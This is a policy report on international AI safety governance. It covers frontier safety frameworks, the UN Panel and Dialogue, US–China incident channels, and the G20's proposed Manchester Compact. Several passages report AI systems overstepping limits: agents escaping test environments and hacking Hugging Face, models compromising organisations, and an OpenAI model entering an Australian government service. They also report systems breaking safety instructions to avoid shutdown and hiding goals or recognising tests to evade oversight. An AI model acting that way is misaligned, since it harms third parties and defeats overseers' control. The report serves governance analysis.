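*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the frameworks of twelve of the 20 signatories. It scores each framework on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores range from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would score 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantify how much risk the company would accept, specify the capabilities at which it would pause development, or provide for a systematic search for unknown risks.

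The 65 criteria go beyond what the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The missing pause points are more serious, because a promise to stop means little if outsiders cannot tell when it applies.

A review by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that three of the eight developers it graded had no public safety framework. All three were Chinese companies: Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not. The institute also observed that Anthropic's policy did not specify how the company would look for new kinds of risk before releasing a model, although Anthropic does run adversarial tests and pays outsiders who find flaws. Both reviews date from late 2025, and some frameworks may have improved since.

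### The International AI Safety Report

The report that Bengio leads has continued more steadily than the declarations. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris and the second before New Delhi. The Bletchley Park summit commissioned it to summarise research on what frontier AI can do and what risks it creates. Bengio's writing team drafts the text from published studies. A panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the drafts, but the writers decide the final text. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the main summary line by line.

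The 2026 edition reaches no firm conclusion on either risk. On biology, it finds that leading models can give detailed laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. It is harder to establish how much practical obstacles still hold novices back. On loss of control, it finds that systems show early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at a level that would let them do so.

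At the panel in New Delhi, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio said that what stood out in 2026 compared with 2025 was the greater autonomy of AI agents. A person using a chatbot sees each answer before acting on it, but an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, so people check less of what it does. He was also concerned by early evidence of how agents behave when they interact with each other.

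The International AI Safety Report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised on the report, told the panel that the report's purpose was to establish what is known. The choice is probably also diplomatic, because governments that disagree about regulation can support a summary of evidence more easily than a list of recommendations. Even so, the United States supported the first edition but not the second.

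This restraint lets a government praise the report and change nothing. Bengio and Nelson both saw a gap between the evidence and the decisions that politicians have to make. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing among them. On biology, for example, they could compare keeping pathogen data out of training with verifying the users of powerful tools. Ministers would then have options to decide between, but choosing which options to include would itself be political, and a government might object to listing a licensing scheme at all.

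### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit, themed "Bridging Innovation and Trust", in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The published plans mention neither biological misuse nor loss of control. "Safe" use could cover both, and the office describes the framework as open enough to include new developments.

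Statements by Swiss ministers suggest that other dangers come before catastrophic risk. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, whose department is leading preparations for the Geneva summit, spoke in July on behalf of about 40 countries. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats to recognise. For the summit, he stressed the participation of developing countries and closer links between rules, science and practical uses.

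The organisers come from several parts of the government. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the summit's Delegate, responsible for overall coordination. Rösti's department for environment, transport, energy and communications works with the foreign and economic ministries. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government has ruled out letting them influence the agenda or political results. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that two ambassadors moderated an early consultation: Thomas Schneider of the communications office and Markus Reubi, the project lead at the foreign ministry.

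ICT4Peace, the Swiss foundation that held the workshop, has been pushing to put the two risks on the agenda. It has promoted a study by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, that counts biological and chemical threats and loss of human control among four extreme risks. According to ICT4Peace, the study proposes a global compact based on minimum safeguards, with no central regulator. The foundation's founder, Daniel Stauffacher, argued for action on extreme risks in the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September and at a conference in Wuzhen, China, in November. In a *Le Temps* article whose opening is reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit*, he recalls that OpenAI agents being tested in a closed environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No published Swiss plan yet includes the compact.

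There are more signs of movement on follow-up, the weak point of the earlier summits. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), which went to the Swiss government, found clear frustration with meetings that produce principles but no implementation. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop asked for reviews between summits, some independent monitoring, and a public register that gives each commitment a named owner and a timetable. Swiss officials told the workshop that they were considering how to make the summit series more permanent without duplicating the UN's work.

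A register would not put biological or loss-of-control risk on the agenda, but it would have shown in February 2025 that the Seoul thresholds were overdue. Someone outside the Swiss government would need to maintain it, because the United Arab Emirates takes over as host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in the Road to Geneva preparatory events until June.

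## What can the United Nations bodies on AI decide?

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, and neither can make binding rules for governments or companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss policy. The Panel's first report covers both biological misuse and loss of control. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its Co-Chairs did not include either risk among the points on which they saw countries starting to agree.

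### Resolution 79/325

Governments promised to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement from a UN summit in September 2024. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have one vote each, set them up on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). No government called for a vote on the resolution.

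| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years | All member states, with companies, researchers and civil society groups |
| Who chooses | The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names; the General Assembly appoints them | The Assembly's president appoints two Co-Chairs, who pick the main topics |
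| What it produces | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and shorter briefs on single themes | A summary by the Co-Chairs |
| Who approves the result | The Panel's members | The Co-Chairs; in 2027 governments should also agree on "common understandings" |
| Next result | First full report, in 2027 | Second meeting, New York, 3–4 May 2027 |

The Secretary-General chose the Panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. China and the United States have two members each. The Co-Chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report.

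The resolution does not let either body inspect a laboratory, demand a company's test results or punish anyone. It does not mention biological misuse or loss of control, although the Dialogue's seven listed subjects include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight". Neither body has a guaranteed budget. UN staff support them within existing resources, and any further support depends on donors.

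The resolution restricts both bodies to the "non-military domain". In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) interprets this as excluding biological and chemical misuse that concerns the military. A terrorist's use of AI to make a pathogen would fall within the Panel's remit, but a government's secret weapons programme would not. The Biological Weapons Convention covers such programmes but still has no scientific body of its own, so AI's usefulness to them could go unassessed by either.

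### The first Dialogue and its summary

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The programme's four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, the "AI divides" between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

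Preparations took six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In UN usage, capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, data, skills and institutions to use and govern AI.

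The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, wrote the summary themselves. It commits no government to anything. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they observed "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
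- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

None of the four areas of convergence mentions biological weapons or loss of control. The first comes closest by referring to risks in general, which a government could accept without having a view on either danger. The programme's third theme had combined safety with making national rules compatible. The fourth area covers compatibility, but no area is devoted to safety.

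The Paris and New Delhi declarations also left out biological and loss-of-control risks, but the hosts of those summits needed signatures, while López and Tammsaar did not. They were reporting where views overlapped, and the governments' own rankings suggest that the overlap was mostly about capacity.

### What the Panel found on the same two risks

The Panel published its report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. The report is much more direct about loss of control, warning that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". The Panel believes the risk grows as people give AI agents more freedom to act, because current oversight cannot reliably catch a model that hides its goals or recognises that it is being tested. The report cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It adds that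 developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which could speed up progress and make later systems harder to control.

The Panel is less certain about biology, and lists malicious use by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It reports that studies show AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions for a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood". The claim about expertise is firmer than the evidence from real laboratories supports, since the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit for novices. It better fits the studies of biology tasks done at a computer.

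Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts saw the Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report converging on risks such as biosecurity. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Bengio has a leading role in both reports and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its claims. The Panel does add standing, since a government that distrusts a report that originated in a British summit may more readily accept one from scientists appointed by the General Assembly.

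Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence. The text still sometimes comes close to recommending them, describing the shift to AI agents as a change that "demands action" and calling a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and the leading developers. A specific proposal, such as a level of biological capability at which companies must withhold a model, would be much harder to reconcile with the Panel's mandate.

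### What governments want from the UN

The United States opposes giving the UN authority over AI. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. American officials had voiced opposition at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's ceremonial launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

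The United States still sent a White House official, Katie Strickland, to Geneva. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* describes her speech as a case for wide adoption of AI, with industry as a "full partner". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports the views of a State Department official, which may leave room for international coordination on some AI risks. An attack with an engineered pathogen would clearly be a real-world harm. Loss of control is harder to classify that way because no catastrophic case has happened.

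China presents itself as a champion of multilateral cooperation on AI. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on bridging AI divides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). At the same time, China is building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July.

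The European Union supported the UN process most warmly of the three. Its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), asked for independent science, warned of a "race to the bottom" and cited recent developments in frontier AI as a reason for timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness. But it mentions biotechnology only as a field that AI is improving, and does not mention loss of control. The Co-Chairs have little to report about biological and loss-of-control risks if governments that regulate frontier AI do not raise them in their speeches.

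The first problem for many developing countries is that others write the rules. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, argues that the Dialogue gives each of them an equal seat. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

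Capacity and safety are more closely linked than they appear in the rankings, because a government that cannot test a model has to trust the developer's account of its biological safeguards. At a session in Geneva, Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab called the "lack of oversight capacity" one of the least-discussed divides. The eTrade for all report on that session lists evaluations and incident reporting among the areas where developing countries need help.

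### What universal membership adds and costs

Countries without frontier developers can contribute evidence that the developers' own governments may lack. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A safeguard against biological misuse could therefore pass all of its developer's tests and still fail in Amharic or Khmer. Speakers of those languages are well placed to find such failures, which a forum limited to rich countries might never hear about.

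Universal membership also gives a text more authority. If governments in the Dialogue ever agreed on wording about loss of control, none could dismiss it as the work of a Western club, as China could with the G7 code.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has to cover seven subjects in two days. If each of the 163 delegations spoke for only three minutes, their statements would fill more than eight hours. In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* warned against reducing the event to scripted national statements and proposed treating the first two Dialogues as one continuous process.

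The process is also slow. Governments promised in September 2024 to hold a Dialogue, held the first one in July 2026 and will not try to agree on a text until 2027. The Panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would double four to eight times between the promise and the second Dialogue.

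Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that UN officials say the Dialogue should connect existing initiatives instead of replacing them. One expert quoted anonymously by Tanner and colleagues compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra. This approach could work for biology, where a treaty, DNA standards and health rules already exist but are often not coordinated with each other. It would help less with loss of control, because there are few international rules to coordinate.

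### Criticism of access and procedure

On 31 July, five coalitions of civil society groups published a joint assessment, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the Co-Chairs but found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that other participants had few chances to engage governments directly.

Their practical requests include individual confirmation of speakers, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and UN help with visas, particularly for participants from the global South. Visa delays and lost speaking slots can exclude people from a meeting that is formally open. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a separate gathering just after the Dialogue asked for more transparency about who shapes the Dialogue's agenda. They also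 discussed a "principle of controllability", which relates more closely to loss of control than anything in the four areas of convergence.

The coalitions did raise biological misuse, asking the Co-Chairs to call for bans or moratoria on several kinds of AI, including systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* contains a similar demand. The four areas of convergence do not include a ban. Applying one would also require a way to decide when an enhancement is meaningful, and evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure that.

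Aneja and Gupta make the more basic objection that researchers and affected communities documented many of these harms long ago, and that the UN lacks the legal authority to turn more discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to separate well-documented harms from open questions, and to develop mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for the well-documented harms. That approach would not suit biological or loss-of-control risks particularly well, because the evidence on both is still incomplete and the purpose of a rule would be to prevent the harm.

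### What 2027 could change

The second Dialogue has a stronger mandate than the first. Its Co-Chairs, Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas". The resolution sets no voting rule for this, so the Co-Chairs will probably seek consensus, and a determined government could keep a subject out of the common understandings.

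The common understandings could name both biological and loss-of-control risks. Diplomats could reuse the wording of the statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the Co-Chairs use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations. The Panel's findings on control would then be hard to leave out. The text would not be binding, but it would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

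That review matters more for the two bodies' future, because the resolution schedules no Dialogue after 2027 and the Assembly may use the review to decide whether both bodies continue. António Guterres, who has promoted them, leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the next Secretary-General will have to argue for keeping them.

As a smaller step, member states could ask the Panel for a brief on biological misuse or on methods for keeping control of AI agents. The Panel's announced plans cover other topics, such as the environment and child safety, but it has offered to take on tasks from member states. A brief would need no treaty and could be ready well before the review. It would be most useful if it compared specific safeguards, since the Panel has already described the problem in general terms.

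The General Assembly could also open negotiations on a treaty by majority vote. It did this for nuclear weapons in 2016, and 122 states adopted a ban the following year, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on loss of control would have the same defect if the United States refused to join.

Only the Security Council can impose duties on all states without their consent, as it did on weapons materials in Resolution 1540. The Council is not bound by the non-military limit, so it could also deal with state weapons programmes. It would first have to find a threat to international peace, which is easier to argue for a terrorist with a pathogen than for an AI system that might one day escape control. Any of the five permanent members could veto the resolution. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary doubted that even the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States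 and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models whose weights anyone can download.

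## What have the largest powers agreed among themselves?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither government has published a definition of an incident, and the passages on AI in their written accounts mention neither biological misuse nor loss of control. The G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, may discuss human control of AI in 2027. The United States has asked G20 members not to create new bodies for governing AI.

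These agreements are limited, but they involve the two governments with the most direct power over frontier developers. The United States and China could make a deal without waiting for 190 other governments.

### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found very limited consensus and no agreement in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting.

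The delegations were badly matched. The think tank Brookings reports that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this mismatch to different aims. China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the Americans wanted to manage specific risks.

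In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 dialogue began, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The understanding covers only the two governments' decisions to use nuclear weapons and would not address a civilian model that escaped its developer's control.

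China and the US had also agreed to arrange a second round of the Geneva talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the US had staffed it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

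Donald Trump and Xi Jinping restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Events over the summer gave officials more to discuss. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several, including a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations that month. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation, so neither government could treat the problem as purely foreign.

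Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the AI talks with China. Before the talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to produce basic terms at most, such as a definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before Xi travelled to Washington.

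### The September texts compared

Xi's state visit, from 23 to 25 September, ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government published its own account instead, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
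| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
| Biological misuse | None | None |
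| Loss of control | None | None |

The two accounts, neither of which is a treaty, match on substance. Both describe the November meeting as the "next" exchange, which implies that the talks before the summit were the first.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Yet the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference doesn't matter in practice if "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI. But if an official took the term literally, an incident involving an ordinary coding agent might not qualify for the channel.

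American and Chinese officials also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A month later the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

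China's Foreign Ministry announced that China and the United States would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum covers much more than AI, but it could help if an AI agent broke into a military network, because officers might be the first to notice the intrusion and to suspect an attack.

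### Shenzhen, and what rests on remarks alone

The presidents met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety and for humans to keep control of the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump told reporters that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

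Much of what the public knows about these talks comes from American officials, and Bessent in particular. None of the following appears in the September texts:

- In May, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.
- In September, American negotiators proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The texts adopted the channel but not this threshold.
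- Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the American side to raise checks on advanced systems before release, and human authority over consequential decisions.
- On 20 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The November remark goes further than the similar Lima statement because it would apply to all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC of the agreement after returning from Shenzhen. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

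Bessent's remark in May is more relevant to biological misuse, since the rogue actors covered by such a protocol would presumably include terrorists seeking a pathogen. A survey of forums should record it as one US official's statement rather than a bilateral commitment, because it does not show that China agreed.

It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a working meeting. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The leaders' conversation may have replaced it.

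### What an incident channel needs

If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and started breaking into American hospital computers, analysts in Washington would see an attack from Chinese addresses and have to decide how to respond. A working channel, which takes more than a telephone line, would let Chinese officials tell them within the hour that nobody had ordered the attack, which computers the agent was using and how to block it.

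| Requirement | Why it matters | What is public, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Each side has to know which kinds of event to report | None |
| Threshold | Serious warnings could get lost among minor ones | None; the United States proposed threats to national security |
| Staff | Somebody with technical knowledge and authority has to answer at any hour | Nobody named |
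| Deadline | A warning is useful only while there is time to act | Bessent promises speed but gives no number |
| Confidentiality | A government will hesitate to report a flaw that the other could exploit or leak | No rule announced |

The governments may have settled some of this in private. They would have good reason not to publish the names of duty officers. Keeping the definition of an incident secret is harder to justify, because the companies that would detect most incidents need to know what to report.

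The usual precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche draws on those Cold War contacts and warns that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A US–Soviet agreement of 1971 may be a better model for the wording, because it put a definition, a threshold and a deadline in one sentence. That sentence obliged each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war.

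Staffing has already caused trouble between Washington and Beijing. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. The choice of Bessent raises a different problem, because a finance ministry can lead a negotiation but probably employs few people who could judge at short notice whether a report about an escaped model was credible.

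Even a well-staffed channel would not guarantee that messages were true. A government could launch an AI-assisted attack and then report it as an accident. Frequent exchanges about small incidents would help, because each side could check the other's reports against its own analysts' findings and learn how far to trust them. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue for talking regularly before the first crisis. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also quotes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information.

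### The 72-hour proposal

The most specific deadline in circulation is about 72 hours. It comes from *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy that draws on the Strategic Foresight Group's plan for a global compact. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, sets about the same notification window.

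The article also suggests what a standard definition of a critical incident could include:

- theft of a model's weights
- an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm
- a failure of biological safeguards
- deception that gets past safety measures
- behaviour outside a system's intended limits
- a significant loss of control

This list names both biological misuse and loss of control, which the September texts do not. However, it has no threshold for most items. "Behaviour outside intended limits" would cover the escape in July and also a coding agent that deleted the wrong folder. If companies reported every such case, the few that mattered would be hard to find.

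The 72 hours would apply to companies, and a government would presumably need more time to assess a report before it warned another. Three days might be acceptable for a stolen model or a weak biological safeguard, but would be far too slow for an agent that was still breaking into computers. GCSP compares the window to practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, but the International Health Regulations give governments only 24 hours once they have assessed an outbreak as a possible emergency. A two-step rule would make more sense, with a short warning within hours and a fuller report after three days.

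A bilateral channel also leaves out every other country, including Australia, which has already had an incident involving an AI model. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. China was not involved, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

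### The G20 and Washington's request

The G20 has 19 member countries, the European Union and the African Union. It cannot adopt treaties and has no permanent secretariat. The country holding that year's presidency sets the agenda and drafts the texts, and leaders adopt their declaration by consensus. In 2019 members endorsed non-binding AI principles taken from the OECD's, so the United States and China have accepted common wording on AI there before.

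The G20 decides by consensus more from habit than because of a written rule. In November 2025, leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration even though the United States had boycotted the summit and objected to the text. A presidency can therefore sometimes go ahead without a member, but the missing member will ignore the resulting text.

The United States holds the G20 presidency for 2026. Before a meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official announced that the United States would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended in person, which is unusual for a meeting of governments.

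That meeting began a series that ends with the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Stan observes that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but governments cite its language when they act at home. If the Miami declaration discouraged new AI bodies, any member that opposed one in 2027 could quote the declaration to the next presidency.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and proposed that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails for it:

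1. AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, which includes keeping it "out of the hands of bad actors".

The first guardrail addresses loss of control more plainly than any summit declaration has, but it sets no test for whether people can intervene. Biological misuse fits under the fourth guardrail, but the text does not name it, so a government could sign with only fraud or cyberattacks in mind. British drafters could fix this by adding the 2024 Seoul statement's phrase on chemical and biological weapons.

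Burnham based the proposal on a letter from the two directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes it at length. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors judged that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

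The passages that Burnham and the press quoted are expert judgement, with no new measurements. But they come from people who test unreleased models, and they are consistent with the institute's report two days later on how frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The passages cover control but not biology, which may partly explain the balance of the four guardrails.

Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. His office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, for other countries to discuss. Draft standards could prove more useful than the compact, because they can specify how quickly an operator should be able to stop an agent and how to test that ability, while a leaders' declaration can fit only a sentence or two about intervention.

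The compact does not have to conflict with Washington's request. None of the four guardrails requires a new institution, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, so an existing body could begin the independent checks. Bessent's agenda for the talks with China also included checks before release. It is less clear whether the Americans would accept independent experts doing the checking, since Kratsios rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". With consensus required, the third guardrail would most likely be made voluntary.

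### China's proposed organisation

China wants the kind of new body that the United States opposes. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its probable headquarters. Its founding agreement received 29 signatures in July 2026, but that is little indication of how many countries will ratify it, fund the organisation or accept any duties.

The 2025 proposal emphasised practical cooperation, wider access to AI for developing countries and better coordination of rules. Those aims appeal to governments that feel shut out of Western forums and overlap with the subjects most governments ranked first in the UN Dialogue. Biological misuse and loss of control are possible topics at best. The G7's code for developers excludes China, and the organisation will have the opposite gap if the United States stays outside.

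An organisation that includes China but not the United States might still do useful work on biology. Many members would probably be countries with young biotechnology industries and no rules on DNA screening, and China could offer them training and software. On loss of control, the organisation could mostly influence how Chinese companies behave, which Beijing can already do without it. Tanner and colleagues see the summer's AI meetings as evidence of a widening divide between the United States and China, and two sets of institutions would make that divide harder to close.

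### Scientists' talks as a way in

Experts sometimes agree on wording that their governments are not ready to discuss. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. These are Track 2 talks, which are unofficial but meant to inform official ones.

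At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for both biological and loss-of-control risks. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. At later meetings, in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, participants discussed emergency preparedness and how to verify that developers respect such limits.

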